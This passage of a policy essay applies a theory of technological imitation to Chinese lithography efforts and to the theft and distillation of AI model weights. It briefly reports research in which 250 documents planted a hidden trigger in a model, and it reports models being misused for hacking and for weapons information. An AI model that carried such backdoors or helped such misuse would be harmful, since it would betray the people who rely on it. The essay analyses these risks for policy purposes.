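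The brothers' argument is weakest against this kind of transfer, because China recruited a group rather than a lone defector. The project could also become a better test of their theory than the J-20. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to chips in commercial products. The Chinese government wants working chips from its machine by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Meeting either date would mean that China had done much of the same work in a third of the time or less, although a first working chip is still some way from a commercial product. That would look a lot like the advantage of backwardness. If the project is still stuck on optics in the mid-2030s, the Gillis will have been right on the most important point, that technology this complex is very hard to imitate.

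### Whether controls speed up Chinese learning

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He is defending his company's revenue, but people without that interest agree with him. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) argues that the controls encourage China to develop its own equipment and buy more from third countries, which ultimately hurts American technological leadership. The Dutch parliament also warned Congress in a letter that Washington could undermine the advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

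The MATCH Act would deal with half of the problem that Reinsch and colleagues describe by closing off Dutch and Japanese suppliers, but it would make the other half worse by helping Chinese toolmakers improve. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an unreliable domestic machine. If it can't buy from ASML, it has to use the domestic machine, and the toolmaker learns from the faults that the chipmaker reports and helps to fix.

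The Gillis' emphasis on practice therefore supports both sides, because Chinese chipmakers get practice at making chips when they can buy lithography machines, and a ban gives Chinese toolmakers practice at building the machines themselves. The argument doesn't establish which effect matters more, but it suggests that toolmaking takes longer to learn. So Dassen could be right that a ban would speed up his Chinese rivals, and those rivals could still need a decade or more.

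Continued sales of chipmaking equipment would not necessarily keep China dependent, since access to Russian jet engines did not stop it from developing its own. Beijing wants its own chip industry for the same strategic reasons. If ASML could sell freely, Beijing would probably still pay for one, but Chinese toolmakers would have fewer customers willing to put up with their early machines.

Huawei's phones offer the best public evidence on how the controls have worked so far. In August 2023, after years of tightening restrictions, the company launched the Mate 60 Pro. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the launch Huawei's dramatic return to the 5G smartphone business. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the phone's main processor on a 7-nanometre process, a generation that Taiwan's TSMC had been mass-producing since 2018. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used immersion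 machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and creates more chances for error.

Opponents of the controls saw the chip as a Chinese breakthrough that pressure had helped to produce. Supporters of the MATCH Act can point out that SMIC relied on imported machines of the type the bill would ban. The supporters' interpretation of this particular chip is better, because Chinese engineers made it with Dutch tools and it is therefore little evidence of what they could do without them.

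In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor of a newer Huawei phone on an improved process. The processor's features were still considerably less dense than those of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, which went into mass production in 2020. SMIC thus kept improving under the controls but did not close the gap, which was about five years in 2023 and at least five years in 2025. A teardown also can't show how many chips SMIC discarded for each one that worked, which would be better evidence of its manufacturing practice than the design is.

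To slow toolmakers as well as chipmakers, export controls probably have to cover the parts that go into the tools. At a congressional hearing on this issue in November 2025, McGuire (2025), who had helped write US technology controls at the White House and the State Department, testified in *Export Control Loopholes* that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are one of the most powerful instruments the United States has in its competition with China. The Shenzhen team's trouble with optics suggests that a few components may matter more than the rest of the machine.

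### Keeping skilled teams at work

Keeping a rival from gaining practice is useful only if the leader keeps up its own. Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in defence production takes decades to build up and "will perish quickly" when people stop using and updating it. Fogbank showed how expensive it can be to lose such experience. This implies that a steady flow of orders protects a technology much as securing the design office does, and that a government that cancels a programme to save money may lose experience that spies could not have stolen.

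For ASML and its American competitors, this is an argument against giving up Chinese customers lightly, since their orders help pay for the engineers who develop new machines. The argument is weaker if chipmakers elsewhere buy the machines that China cannot have, because the engineers stay busy and little know-how is lost. But if demand falls, the controls could leave experienced teams without enough work.

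## What the argument implies for AI model weights

Washington restricts chip exports largely to slow China's progress in AI. Mauro Gilli has co-written several works that deal with AI, mostly its military use, but he doesn't appear to have discussed the theft of AI models.

### What Gilli has said about AI

In the 2019 article, Gilli and Gilli doubted that AI could replace human intuition and expected armed forces to find AI hard to use. They argued that a country would have to invest massively in many disciplines and learn by trial and error to fit AI into weapons, and that the extra software would make those weapons even harder to copy. But they left open whether new methods of production would change how imitation works.

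In a policy brief later that year, Gilli and Gilli addressed the fear that AI would give countries without a long-established arms industry a cheap way to compete militarily. They replied that disruption, like imitation, had become more demanding. In *NATO-Mation*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2020) then advised NATO on adopting AI. General André Lanata wrote in the foreword that the technology itself mattered less than the changes in organisation and culture that armed forces would have to make to benefit from it. His view is consistent with the brothers' emphasis on absorptive capacity.

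Gilli, Gilli and Zaccagnini (2022) apply the argument to AI most directly in *Exploring the Benefits of a New Force Enabler*, a study of Italy. They attribute the country's lag in military AI to a narrow digital base, a lack of large AI companies and limited funds. Italy had probably only one programme devoted entirely to military AI, with €190 million for 2021–2035, or less than €13 million a year. The authors also question whether joining multinational projects, such as the Tempest fighter, would give Italy the experience to catch up.

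According to the Italian study, commercial companies lead in AI and armed forces try to keep up. This is in tension with the 2019 article's argument that civilian industry no longer helps much in making advanced weapons. A country with strong civilian AI companies, such as China, therefore has an advantage that a country with good carmakers lost decades ago.

Mauro Gilli's record on drones is a reason to treat his scepticism with caution. In 2019 he told Gady that earlier predictions of widespread drone warfare now looked "surreal", because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and much harder to build and operate than people had assumed. That was a fair description of large, American-style drones. But Russia and Ukraine have since used small, cheap drones in enormous numbers, and these spread quickly because they didn't have to match the best drones.

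### A file that already works

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. A weights file is most of the finished product, unlike blueprints for a fighter jet that somebody still has to build. Anyone with a copy, suitable chips and fairly standard software can run the model.

A file of model weights resembles a finished lithography machine more than the drawings of one, because the developer's trial and error has gone into the numbers. A thief benefits from that work without having to understand it, and even the developer can't fully explain why a particular set of weights works. Unlike the machine, the file never wears out and costs almost nothing to copy.

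The Gillis argued that imitation is worthwhile when the means of using a foreign design are cheap and the know-how spreads easily. Both conditions largely hold for someone who only wants to run a stolen model, and the main obstacle is getting enough chips. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which one or two servers can provide. Serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips, so US chip controls would still limit how widely China could use a stolen model.

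A thief who has the weights can also do more with the model than a paying customer can. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to develop a competitor.

### What a thief would still lack

Lohn (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, the algorithms and tacit knowledge used to train it, and the chips it runs on. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made this distinction in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April 2026 testimony to a congressional commission.

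The Gillis' argument applies poorly to model weights but much better to training. The weights file doesn't contain the training data, the methods for preparing it, or a record of failed experiments. It also lacks the judgement of the staff, who decide which data to leave out, which results to trust and when to abandon an expensive training run. A thief can adapt the stolen model with further training, but needs much of this knowledge to build its successor. Meanwhile, the developer's staff are already working on the next model.

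A thief may also have trouble trusting the stolen weights. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and he thinks the Chinese government may fear that foreign developers could use such triggers.

Lohn thinks China has mixed incentives to steal model weights. China blocks American AI services, and its companies compete mainly by offering cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many uses. He saw a stronger motive to steal Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that China could not try out for itself.

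His testimony also challenges the Gillis more seriously, on know-how in every industry. Companies are reorganising their work around AI agents and digitising their procedures and institutional knowledge as they do so. Lohn's example is an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only teams of engineers with decades of experience can keep running. As companies record that experience for their agents, hackers can steal more of it.

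This weakens Ashton Carter's point about knowledge that cannot be written down, because companies now have a commercial reason to write down as much as they can. Such records would probably help a thief most with the reasons behind design choices, which blueprints leave out, and less with skills that engineers can't put into words. Lohn gives no example of anyone using stolen records this way, so for now this is a plausible prediction.

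### How much a stolen model is worth

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Suppose a rival's own models trail by three months and it steals the best released model today. It would have had an equally good model in three months anyway, so the theft gives it a head start of roughly three months, or two if it needs a month to start using the stolen model.

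A longer gap makes the theft more valuable. In April 2026 Lohn told the commission that Chinese models had tended to trail by about half a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the same theft would be worth about twice as much for hacking.

An unreleased model is also worth more to a thief. If the developer would have kept it in-house for another four months, and a rival would have needed three months after the release to catch up, stealing it gains the rival seven months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, calls the theft of such models the real risk to US interests. Companies may be using them to automate AI research, and a thief who did the same could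 gain more than seven months, because each model would help build the next.

This calculation probably understates the total value of copying, because the three-month gap already reflects whatever Chinese companies have learned from American models. Without that help they might be much further behind, but nobody can observe how far.

A stolen AI model is useful almost at once but may be outdated within a year. Stolen F-22 designs, by contrast, would still be valuable twenty years after the aircraft entered service, but China couldn't use them to build an F-22.

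### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it on their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to transfer the reasoning abilities of its large R1 model to smaller ones. The Cipher Brief warns that a thief could do the same with stolen weights, and that the smaller model would need fewer chips.

But a company can also distil a rival's model without having its weights, which is a separate problem for the Gillis' argument. They quote a finding that face-to-face interaction is the most effective way to pass on tacit knowledge, which helps explain why imitators learn so little from stolen documents. Distillation passes on skills that nobody has written down, without the two companies' engineers having to meet. The imitator can collect millions of the model's answers and use them as worked examples.

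OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have all accused China of training models on their outputs, a practice called distillation, as Lohn notes. In June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

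Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

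Distillation seems more likely to be one of several factors in Chinese AI progress. An imitator still needs a capable model of its own to train, plenty of chips, and staff who can choose useful questions and recognise bad answers. Chinese AI companies have a lot of this absorptive capacity. Cutting off access would provide better evidence. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated developers in June over suspected distillation, and if Chinese models keep pace after enough such measures, their makers' own skill must explain more of the progress.

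### Can AI supply the missing know-how?

AI could also help a thief use conventional blueprints. A capable model may be able to explain an unfamiliar design, suggest a substitute for a material the thief can't obtain, or work out why a part keeps failing. Just Security describes such a future model as an "on-demand technical consultant".

The article reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers by asking them straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably fall under US arms-export rules in at least one category. However, nobody checked the answers by building anything, which is where the Gillis would expect the difficulties to begin.

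More recent evidence counts against their view that AI can only complement human creativity. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, which he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The work was a collaboration, and Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

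Models have also become much better at practical jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

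Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) is less encouraging for a would-be imitator. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Avoiding these faults takes judgement, which the Gillis say engineers gain through long practice.

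AI will probably replace experience soonest where a computer can check results quickly, as with mathematical proofs or code. Training AI models is partly work of this kind, so the know-how that someone who steals model weights lacks may be easier to replace than the know-how for a jet engine. An engine maker still has to cast the blade, run the engine and find out why it broke. AI can suggest better experiments and reduce the number needed, but much of the necessary data exists only inside companies that have already done the tests.

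### From a model to a military

A country with an excellent model still has to fit it into its armed forces, and the Gillis' warning about trial and error is most relevant at this stage. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. CSET, which published the study, says the requests cover AI for all domains of warfare, including software that combines data from different sensors and systems to help commanders choose targets.

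The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the same researchers found the Chinese military testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence and ship tracking. This suggests China has begun the experimentation that the Gillis consider unavoidable. But a request for proposals shows what an army wants to buy, and is weak evidence of whether the product works or officers trust it.

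A stolen chatbot would do little to solve these problems, because combining radar and sonar readings requires data from Chinese sensors, and a targeting system has to work with Chinese weapons and communications. The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, so it doesn't need stolen weights to start practising.

Hacking is the main exception, since it needs no new aircraft or ships and a stolen model can work with tools hackers already have. Lohn reports that a Chinese attacker used Anthropic's models in a series of attacks on real victims, though he adds that, as of April 2026, AI's boost to China's hacking was still more hypothetical than real. The Gillis' argument is therefore little reassurance if a stolen model has strong hacking abilities.

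### Securing and controlling weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and said it would have stifled American innovation.

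A licence requirement does little to stop theft, because a thief can take the weights without a licence. The rule's security conditions for companies that stored weights abroad might have been more useful. It also exempted models whose developers publish the weights.

The US government tried a stricter approach in June 2026. Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. The government has since gone back to letting companies decide which customers are safe. The Atlantic Council thinks this is already failing, because a restricted Chinese company can legally buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. It wants AI companies and their resellers to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and allies to adopt similar rules.

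Distillation is harder to regulate. Lohn says it is unclear whether existing American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026 might help make it explicitly illicit, but he doubts the bill is strong enough.

People who want to protect the weights themselves disagree about how much to demand of developers. The Cipher Brief article proposes that the government share threat intelligence and publish voluntary security guidelines. Lohn wants mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies large enough to afford them. He also thinks developers should have to prove they can protect their technology before Congress helps them with energy, finance or lighter regulation. His case is stronger, because a company bears the full cost of good security while the whole country shares the harm from a theft.

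The Gillis' argument implies that a country can withstand some leaks of weapon designs if it keeps its skilled teams at work. A single leak of an AI model's weights can give away a working product, so securing the weights matters much more. Skilled teams still matter for future models, and Lohn recommends visas and a more welcoming climate to attract foreign researchers and keep them in the United States.

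Security can also reduce a developer's lead. If stealing a model saves a rival three months, security rules that delay the developer's work by three months shrink its lead about as much as the theft they prevent. That reasoning doesn't hold for a model that a hacker could use to do serious damage, because a few weeks of access might be enough.
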